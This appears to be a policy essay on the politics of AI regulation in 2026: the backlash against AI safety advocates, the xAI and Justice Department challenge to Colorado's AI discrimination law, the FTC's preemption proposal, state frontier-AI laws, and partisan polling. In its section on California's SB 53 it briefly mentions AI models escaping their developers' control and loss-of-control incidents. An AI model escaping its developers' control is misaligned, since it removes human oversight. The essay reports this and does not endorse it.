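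The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges more broadly that effective altruists had prepared a campaign for a government-mandated slowdown and used the hack and later events to promote it. The Review, a conservative student newspaper, has no obvious financial stake. Its evidence includes people's past jobs, political donations and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also notes that Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. The article shows convincingly that many of these people know each other and share funders. But groups that had expected an AI accident for years would have reacted quickly to one whether or not they had a joint plan.

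Sacks has made a narrower charge, that the testing organization METR is too close to Anthropic to count as independent. This charge deserves to be taken seriously whatever the politics of those involved, because people who move between a company and its examiner create a familiar conflict of interest. A member of Anthropic's safety team left for METR in late August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

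### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% unless governments impose stronger rules or the companies slow down together.

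That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman echoed him. Trump replied on Monday, September 14, with six posts on his social network (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" even wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia. He added that the people spreading it and those opposing data centers were "the same people" who had warned about climate change.

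These posts were party cues, signals from a politician to supporters about what to think of an issue. They could work even on a supporter who didn't know what an AI agent is, because they listed the warning alongside things he already disbelieved. They also presented extinction risk and data centers as a single cause with one set of enemies, an example of bundling by an opponent.

Other Republicans repeated the cue in milder form. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters the next day that the hoax was the claim that everybody would be dead in ten years. Few advocates say that extinction within ten years is certain, so someone can agree with Johnson on that point and still want strict rules. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprinted the posts with approval but acknowledged "some legitimate concerns" about AI and data centers, mostly about energy.

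Trump has his own reasons to want the industry to grow. *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, in the left-leaning New Republic, notes that he announced the $500 billion Stargate investment project and that his financial disclosures show millions of dollars in purchases of shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. He and his allies also see the warnings as an obstacle to economic growth, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). These interests may help explain why he sent the cue.

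### The campaign to attach a label

While Trump was posting, a Pentagon account said that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Later that month, a White House memo attacked effective altruism as alarmist, globalist and cult-like. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", a reference to its concern for farmed animals. Sacks wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

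The most direct attempt to place AI safety on the left came from Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military. Sankar compared AI safety with Marxism-Leninism, arguing that both movements claim special knowledge of where humanity is going and conclude that an enlightened few must restrain everybody else for their own good. The comparison is too broad, because it would apply equally to engineers who ask for limits on nuclear reactors. Whether such people are a self-appointed vanguard depends on whether they are right about the danger and whether voters can overrule them.

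In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine lines of argument. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and claiming that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Use of all nine jumped immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that the AI industry supports.

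Johnston isn't neutral either, since he works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against misconduct by AI companies, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. His data show that people with money at stake took a large part in the backlash, but the data are weaker evidence that anyone organized it. He searched for accounts that attacked AI safety, so he can't say what share of all criticism came from the industry. Coxon's thread drew 173 million views, so one would expect a sudden burst of replies even if every critic had acted alone. Johnston also found that commentators with no known ties to the industry posted heavily, as did a few on the left who think the warnings are hype.

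There is firmer evidence of paid persuasion about China's AI progress. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that marketing agencies had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present that progress as a threat. The money came from Build American AI, the sister organization of Leading the Future, an industry-funded group that spends millions against candidates who favor regulation. *Obsolete*, whose author is writing a critical book about the industry, adds that Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI with two accounts, one that mocked "doomers" and another that posed as a doomer and posted violent messages. If they are right, some of the extremism that critics blamed on AI safety came from its opponents.

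The attacks on Coxon relied on little evidence. The Daily Wire's *only a few people win from ai hysteria everyone else loses* concluded from his short time at Anthropic that he had joined intending to quit. But he left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, so a planned stunt would have cost him money. Coxon says he made the decision alone, then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. They quickly spread his statements, and some of their groups have funders connected with effective altruism. His background is hardly left-wing. In London he belonged to a community of "rationalists" that had gained a foothold in British politics through Dominic Cummings, an architect of Brexit.

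Critics of the warnings also contradicted one another about whether regulation would help or hurt the biggest companies. Some said that Coxon's exit was part of a plot to win regulations that favor those companies, while Trump wrote that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule could have either effect but not both, and a conservative who heard both claims would learn only that the people asking for regulation had a hidden motive.

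The administration still took up some of the AI safety advocates' proposals while pushing the advocates themselves aside, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* report. At the end of September, Trump signed an agreement with the heads of AI companies on who should oversee their systems. Sacks said professional auditors, not nonprofits, should check the systems. Trump then put him on a new task force with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who has compared talk of extinction to a death cult. Brad Carson, who co-founded the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, accused Trump's allies of smearing anybody who promotes meaningful regulation. So far the label has been applied more to certain people than to the idea that somebody should inspect powerful AI.

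### A right that disagrees with itself

Cues from the president have the most influence when the rest of his party has no settled view, and conservatives hold several views on AI. The American Conservative sorts them into three loose camps.

Religious and populist conservatives tend to be skeptical of AI. They fear for jobs, children and local communities, and they dislike the power of a few technology companies, which the Trump ally Steve Bannon calls "technofeudalism". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah have voiced such worries. Many in this camp welcomed the Pope's recent encyclical on the dangers of AI. Their proposals usually concern issues such as children's access to chatbots and where data centers are built, so it would be a mistake to assume they all fear human extinction.

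The techno-optimists, including Sacks and Andreessen, are fewer, but they have money and hold top government positions. They expect AI to bring cures for diseases and rapid economic growth, believe the United States is in a race with China, and want Congress to stop states from writing their own AI laws.

Most elected Republicans fall between the optimists and the skeptics. They generally favor business and oppose regulation, and many know little about AI. They usually side with the optimists while making minor concessions to the skeptics. A party cue can move this group most easily because its members are the least committed to any position.

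Democrats can also send cues without meaning to. The blogger thezvi reported in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that after Coxon's resignation lawmakers rushed to get briefings on extinction risk, "especially but not exclusively Democrats". A book on the subject had already convinced one of them, Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Each Democrat who takes up the cause helps its advocates but also makes it easier to describe as a Democratic cause. The Malones write that Barack Obama wants his party to make AI regulation a priority, and they treat this as the moment when an obscure argument among computer scientists started to matter to everyone else. Opinion polls can show how far ordinary Republicans have followed either cue.

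### What advocates can control

Writers have the most control over their own wording. Someone who means that people may lose the power to switch off an AI system can say so, rather than using "safety" both for that and for a filter on rude jokes. This is easy and would remove one source of confusion, but it can't stop Google from calling its filters a safety feature, or a headline writer from shortening "loss of control" to "AI safety".

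Organizations can choose which remedies to support, within limits. A bill on dangerous models can leave out housing and hiring and have a Republican sponsor. But any effective rule will cost somebody money, and those who pay will have a reason to call it left-wing, however narrow it is.

They can also decide whom to hire and which donors to approach, although this takes years and doesn't change past grants. Disclosure is quicker. A group for conservatives that named its founders and funders at launch would still have critics, but they would have no hidden backers to expose. The Center for AI Safety could not have made The Dossier friendly, but disclosure could have made the story duller.

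Advocates have almost no control over what a president posts. At most, they can win over other politicians in his party beforehand, so that his supporters hear more than one view from their own side. Obernolte's bill suggests this is possible. They can do even less about a determined opponent. Coxon's warning was about extinction, but within days opponents had still made it part of a story about left-wing money.

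It is harder to say how much the association with campaigns against discrimination contributed. The "woke left" was one of Johnston's nine lines of attack, and several others concerned effective altruism, its donors or METR. An organization that had never mentioned discrimination would have avoided some of the abuse in September 2026, but probably not most of it.

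## How governments have treated rules on discrimination and rules on AI risk

Laws are a better test of the left-wing label than posts on X, because officials who attack a law usually have to give reasons. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and California and New York later passed laws on catastrophe. Neither kind of law covers the other's subject. If discrimination is what turns the right against AI regulation, the federal government should have attacked only Colorado's law. It did attack that law first, in court and by name, but it has also tried to override the laws on catastrophe.

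### What Colorado enacted

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered software that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's job, education, loan, insurance, housing, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers of such systems and the organizations that use them (deployers) would have had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management program, assess each system every year, tell people in advance that software would help decide their case, and explain any unfavorable decision. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

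Two passages caused most of the legal trouble. The first defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected trait, so the law covered disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The second exempted systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

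Democrats sponsored the law, but several prominent Democrats disliked it. Governor Jared Polis signed it with a statement warning that it might hurt innovation and competition, and Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* reports that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the law, voiced similar concerns and successfully pressed for a delay from February to June 2026. They said they were worried about the burden on business, not DEI, so part of the opposition was unrelated to whether discrimination is a left-wing subject.

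### Washington's orders and a Senate vote

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban made no exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Polis supported the idea, as Westword notes. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Senators were less united than the margin suggests. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, was worried about children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Other Republicans objected to Washington overriding the states. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost. The vote shows that Republicans would protect state AI laws taken together, but not that they would have protected a law solely on discrimination or solely on extinction.

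Three weeks later President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy a language model only if the model meets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". A supplier can meet the neutrality principle by being open about any ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the standing instructions it gives the model.

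Trump's definition of DEI covers very different things. It includes "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which few people would defend, but also the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which a model may need to discuss if someone asks about them. It also includes discrimination by race or sex, so a language model that rated women lower would arguably violate the order. The order does not mention catastrophe or loss of control. It applies only to what the government buys, and Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the ...".

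On December 11, 2025, he went much further with Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Fortune (2026), the order also directed the Commerce Department to list problematic laws and threatened to withhold broadband money and other grants from states that had them. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or those protecting consumers and children.

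Trump justified the order by saying that companies faced a patchwork of state rules, that some states were regulating business outside their borders, and that some were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models. As an example of the bias, he cited Colorado's law, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results" (quoted in Colorado Politics, *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*, 2025). A law that didn't mention discrimination would avoid the objection about bias but not the other two.

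### The case against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, sets out its four claims:

- The law violated freedom of speech by making xAI change the output of its chatbot, Grok, and publish statements about how it reduces bias.
- It interfered with interstate commerce by reaching work done outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices.
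- It was too vague, because it left key terms for the attorney general to fill in later.
- It violated the Equal Protection Clause by exempting efforts to increase diversity while reaching other unequal effects.

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI bias law on April 24. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), this was the first time the federal government had directly joined a suit against a state AI law. The department adopted only the equal protection argument. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its civil rights division, said that laws making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" are illegal. The department accused states such as Colorado of advancing "a radical, far left worldview at odds with the Constitution", as quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado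 AI Law*.

According to National Law Review (2026), the department argued that Colorado would hold companies liable for unequal outcomes on the basis of "statistics alone", so companies would adjust their software until the outcomes evened out to avoid liability. Because jobs and college places are limited, improving one group's chances this way would reduce another's. The department argued that Colorado would in effect be making companies discriminate on purpose to prevent unintentional discrimination, and that the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to do this. It separately argued that the diversity exemption authorized intentional discrimination without the strong justification that the Constitution requires.

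*Ricci*, the firefighters' case, supports the argument, because New Haven discriminated out of fear of a disparate impact claim. The argument also applies to an employer who adds points to every woman's score, but not to one who drops an irrelevant penalty for gaps in employment, because nobody's score then depends on sex.

### The case for Colorado

CNA reported that Weiser's office declined to comment when the Justice Department joined the suit. The case stalled before any judge ruled on whether the law was constitutional, but the law's text supports a substantial defense.

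The definition in Colorado's law covers only "unlawful" differences. Employment law lets employers defend a practice as a business necessity, so a statistical gap starts an inquiry but does not decide it. If "unlawful" has its usual meaning, "statistics alone" is an inaccurate description of the law.

The law also required reasonable care and set no target for outcomes. Companies that met its documentation rules would have had a presumption in their favor. A bank could have complied by testing its software and removing any criterion that excluded many Black applicants without predicting defaults. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law never expressly told companies to embed ideological bias, though it did require them to take measures against discrimination.

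Trump's claim about "false results" depends on the assumption that a system's original output is true and that correcting a disparity makes it less so. A correction can reduce accuracy when a company forces equal error rates on groups with different base rates. But retraining the hospital software to predict illness instead of cost would have made it both better at identifying patients who needed care and fairer to Black patients.

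A defender can also say that the diversity exemption did not make anything legal, because it removed some conduct from this state law but left federal civil rights law in place. An employer who rejected white applicants because of their race would still have violated Title VII. The legislators also wrote of expanding a pool of applicants, which most naturally means advertising a job more widely rather than deciding whom to hire.

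The speech claim looks weak for software that rejects loan applications, because rejecting a loan is closer to a business decision than to an opinion. The legislators also excluded most chatbots that only answer questions, so the law would probably have covered Grok only when somebody used it to help make a consequential decision.

But the law's own wording weakens this defense in two ways. First, the law exempted diversity efforts. If the definition covered only unlawful differences, that exemption could matter only for efforts that would otherwise have been unlawful, which is close to what the Justice Department alleged. Legislators may have added the exemption out of caution, as they often do, but it invited the allegation. Second, the law excluded a chatbot only if its usage policy banned "discriminatory or harmful" content, which gives xAI a stronger free speech argument.

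On balance, the claim that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate is weaker than the claim that it had exempted some companies that chose to. A court that agreed might have struck down the exemption and kept the duty of care. Supporters of the law could also have avoided much of the trouble by leaving the exemption out, and they would have lost little if it protected only outreach.

### The replacement

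On April 27 Weiser agreed not to enforce the law while legislators considered replacing it, as Konnath reported in *Colo. AG Agrees To Pause Enforcement Of Landmark AI Law* (2026). They replaced it in May with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law has no separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, no required impact assessment or risk management program, and no diversity exemption. Deployers must tell people that software will influence a decision about them and, if the outcome is unfavorable, explain the software's role within 30 days. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the original evidence, have the authority to overrule the software, and be someone who "does not default to the system output". The doctors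 in the hospital study showed that such deference to software is a real problem.

Developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination statutes when their software influences a decision, and they share liability according to fault. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or contracted for.

Only Democrats sponsored the 2024 law, but several Republicans, including at least six state senators, sponsored its replacement. This is the best evidence from Colorado that dropping the discrimination duty wins conservative support. However, legislators also dropped most of the paperwork requirements, which Republicans who dislike regulation had reason to welcome too.

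The lawsuit cannot have caused the retreat by itself. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, traces the new version to a working group of businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts that Polis had convened the previous autumn. The group published its proposal on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued. But it was already under federal pressure, because Trump had signed the December order by then.

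Weiser's office published draft rules for the new law on August 11 and scheduled a hearing on them for October 26. xAI's suit was still open in October, although the legislature had replaced the law that the suit challenged (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Enforcement will pass to Jena Griswold, who won the race to succeed Weiser (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

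### The federal objection to the narrower law

Colorado had dropped most of what its opponents attacked, but the federal government was still not satisfied. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Trump had asked for such a statement in the December order.

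Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids companies to deceive customers. The FTC (2026) argues that people expect an AI system to aim for accuracy, so a company that secretly steers its answers toward some other goal may be deceiving them. On this argument, a state law that requires such steering conflicts with the federal law and is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and it is "implied" when Congress never said so but the two conflict.

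The commission used Colorado as its example. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) notes that the state had already repealed the provision in question. The commission acknowledged the changes but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", because developers who can be sued for discrimination are under pressure to alter what their models produce.

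This reasoning is too broad. The new law mainly confirms that existing rules against discrimination apply when software helps make the decision. If that is improper pressure, so is applying Title VII, a federal law, to a company that sells hiring software. The commission's position would be stronger if it objected only to liability for unequal effects, the kind conservatives dispute. But Colorado's older statutes also forbid disparate treatment, and a developer who removes a penalty for being a woman also alters the output.

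The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also says that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully describing what its model aims to do. A developer that publicly explained how it corrected its software for bias could perhaps comply with both federal and state law, which would leave much less conflict for preemption to resolve.

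Opinions differ on how much force the statement would have. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who sent the commission a comment, told Stateline that its effect would be "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". He added that a federal effort to decide what counts as neutral raises its own free speech problems. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, found free speech concerns even among people who favor preemption. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations asked the commission to withdraw the proposal.

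An evenhanded regulator could use the same theory against the right. KUNC, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Musk has repeatedly adjusted Grok to please users who want more right-wing answers. A company that did that without telling its customers would be steering its system toward an ideological goal as much as a company that did it for diversity.

The sequence is discouraging for advocates who hope to make a rule acceptable by removing its left-coded parts. Trump's July 2025 order covered only federal purchases. A year later, the administration was applying the same idea to private companies and to a state law that no longer had its own definition of algorithmic discrimination.

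### Laws on catastrophe without discrimination duties

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example after a model helps make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed days after Trump's December order, has similar requirements. Illinois' SB 315 also covers frontier models and imposes no duties concerning discrimination.

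Leaving discrimination out gives these laws real legal protection, as a comparison with xAI's four claims against Colorado suggests:

| Claim against Colorado's law | Could a company use it against a frontier AI law? |
|---|---|
| Free speech | Partly. Companies must publish safety plans, but need not change a chatbot's opinions. |
| Interstate commerce | Yes. Most of the work also happens outside the state, except in California. |
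| Vagueness | Less easily, where the law defines catastrophe with numbers. |
| Equal protection | No. The laws do not treat or classify anybody by race or sex. |

The Justice Department's Colorado complaint relied entirely on the claim in the last row, so the department could not simply reuse it against SB 53. Companies can still use the claims in the other rows. xAI has also sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a district court refused to block that law while the case proceeds, and xAI has appealed.

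The omission has given frontier laws much less political protection. In March 2026, Axios predicted in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the administration would target the California and New York laws first, because the December order concerned laws already enacted. In court, the administration targeted Colorado first. But also in March, it published a national framework and asked Congress to enact it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) describes the framework as a call to stop states from enforcing both safety and discrimination restrictions. Lawmakers from states with either kind of law objected.

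Officials also attacked frontier laws for reasons unrelated to discrimination. David Sacks argued that the administration had to act because states such as Colorado were imposing "woke ideology" on the industry. But in October 2025, shortly after Anthropic supported SB 53, he accused the company of frightening people to win regulations that would suit it, and of damaging startups by encouraging state laws.

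The most telling case came from Utah, a Republican state. In February 2026 the White House told the state's lawmakers that it opposed HB 286, a bill by Doug Fiefia that would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. Compact's *On AI, Trump Should Support Red States*, a conservative opinion piece, calls Sacks' explanation a "canard", because the first major target of the administration's campaign was not a blue state. The bill had a Republican sponsor, went before a Republican legislature and contained no rule on discrimination, so it is hard to see what its supporters could have changed to make it look less left-wing.

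Frontier laws have nevertheless survived and in some places expanded. The Senate's vote left states free to write them, and Congress had not passed a replacement for the ban by the summer of 2026. Fortune reported in June that leading members of both parties had criticized a bipartisan House draft. In September, after the summer's hacking incidents, Newsom ordered California's agencies to recommend new safety plans, which Mills expects to include outside evaluators and wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents. Colorado was narrowing its rule on discrimination that year.

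### Other differences between the laws

Colorado's law differed from SB 53 in other ways that matter as much as its focus on discrimination in explaining why it failed. Laws on any subject usually face less opposition when fewer organizations have to pay for them. Colorado's applied to banks, hospitals, schools, landlords and employers, all of which would have had to pay for assessments. SB 53 applies mainly to a few very large developers, and at least one of them supported it.

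States have also scaled back legislation on catastrophe when it placed heavier duties on companies. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. SB 53 replaced that duty with publication and reporting requirements, much as Colorado later replaced its own duty of care with notices and explanations. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned companies from releasing models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before the act became final. Cost to companies explains these retreats at least as well as ideology does, since a Republican governor vetoed Virginia's bill on high-risk AI and discrimination as "burdensome" six months after Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed California's bill on catastrophe partly because of its burden on business.

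Texas and Connecticut would make better comparisons, though neither can settle the matter yet. Texas kept a rule against discrimination by AI but required proof of intent, which brings the rule close to the anti-classification view. Trump did not name Texas in the December order. This suggests that the administration objects more to one definition of discrimination than to the subject itself, though the omission may also reflect that Texas is a Republican state. Connecticut combined the two concerns in one law, which advocates of separation advise against. Its 2026 law says that using automated software is no defense to a claim of employment discrimination, and it also protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. If the federal government attacks one part of that law and ignores the other, the case will be more informative than any comparison between states, because both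 parts have the same sponsors and governor.

The same few officials shaped the federal orders, the framework and the lawsuit, so these hostile actions are not independent tests and may reflect one decision. A future administration might sort the laws differently. No court has yet ruled on the argument that Colorado's law compelled discrimination.

Utah's bill and the March framework show that a law without discrimination duties won't necessarily be left alone. But these few cases are much weaker evidence that omitting those duties doesn't help. Omitting them removes the equal protection argument, and frontier laws have so far avoided a suit like the one the Justice Department joined in Colorado.

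### Agencies that dropped fairness

Some governments have separated the two subjects within their own agencies. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

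Research on control continued after the institute dropped bias, and that July the institute announced a £15 million program on alignment with partners from several countries. But the government was Labour, and nobody has shown that it would have cut research on control if the institute had kept working on bias. The change may have been aimed partly at Washington, since it was announced three days after the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

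In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers working with the American AI Safety Institute. The earlier instructions had encouraged researchers to find and fix discriminatory behavior related to race, gender, age or wealth. The new ones asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

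In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, which Colorado's legislators had used as a standard for reasonable care. The same plan called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems and for testing frontier models for dangers to national security. It also called for a review of the states' "AI regulatory climate" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights*, 2025). An administration hostile to the phrase "AI safety" was therefore willing to pay for some of the research if it had another name, though it still opposed state regulation. This is a stronger argument for choosing words carefully than for staying away from people who study discrimination.

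### Both duties in one European law

The European Union put the two subjects into one statute, the AI Act of 2024. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. Developers of the most powerful general models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which under the act's code of practice include loss of control.

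The act passed with both sets of duties in it, but one set has since been delayed. The rules for general models began to apply in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due a year later, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Officials explained that the technical standards were not ready, and businesses had been asking for simpler rules. As in Colorado, the delay affected the duties that applied to the largest number of ordinary businesses.

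European legislators could combine rules on discrimination and AI risk more easily than Americans can. EU law has long prohibited "indirect discrimination", which is close to what Americans call disparate impact, so a duty to check software for unequal effects did not reopen the question of what equality means. An American legislator who copied the EU's AI Act would also be adopting the European view that unequal effects can be discrimination.

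## What supporters of each party think about different AI risks

American voters are less divided over AI than the Justice Department's case against Colorado might suggest, and the division is recent. In 2024, Republicans were still more worried about AI than Democrats were. Democrats now worry more, but the size of the gap depends on the risk. In a large poll from October 2026, the gap was widest on economic inequality.

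### How the parties changed places

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The percentages who chose "more concerned" were:

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 |
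| 2024 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 |

Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as its supporters. Concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2022 and 2023, and the parties diverged after that. Most of the later change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. The views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly.

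The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, while the share who felt both equally grew from 31% to 40%. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. By 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%, so the parties had switched places almost entirely because Democrats' views changed.

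Pew carried out its latest survey in June 2026, before the Hugging Face hack and before Trump called the warnings a hoax that September, so neither event can explain why the parties' levels of concern had already crossed. One possible cause is the change of president in January 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively that March, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats who trusted the EU more than the United States probably had the Trump administration in mind. But Republican concern had started to fall by 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so the change of president can't be the full explanation unless that first four-point drop was noise.

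Age can divide opinion on AI more than party does. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens what effect AI would have on the country. Among Democrats, 45% expected a negative effect, compared with 38% of Republicans. The gap between people under 30 (53%) and people over 65 (32%) was three times as wide.

### Gaps by type of risk

"Concern about AI in daily life" could mean almost anything. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about particular risks between October 9 and 13, 2026, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results. The percentages who saw a "high risk" from the growth of AI were:

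| Risk | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More economic inequality | 66 | 57 | 36 | 30 |
| Human extinction | 40 | 34 | 24 | 16 |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 68 | 63 | 55 | 13 |

Majorities in both parties also saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and that it would eliminate many jobs.

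The gap on inequality stands out, which is not surprising, since Democrats and Republicans disagreed about economic inequality long before ChatGPT. The other two gaps are too close in size to rank. Ipsos put several questions to only half the sample, and if about 400 supporters of each party answered a question, the gap could be off by six or seven points in either direction. In relative terms, though, the parties differ more on extinction. Democrats were about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of extinction, but only 1.2 times as likely to see a high risk of people losing the ability to decide for themselves.

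Democrats are modestly more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from AI. A month after the president had told Republicans that the risk was a hoax, a quarter of them still considered it high, as did 40% of Democrats.

The gap widens when people judge what the government is doing. In the same poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was not doing enough to regulate AI. Some of those Democrats were probably judging Trump, since 92% of Democrats disapproved of his handling of AI. Republicans were also split on his handling of it. Among those who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, 80% approved, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

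### Why an earlier poll doesn't give a trend

In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. That gap of 7 points is smaller than October's 16, but the difference may not mean that the parties have moved apart on extinction.

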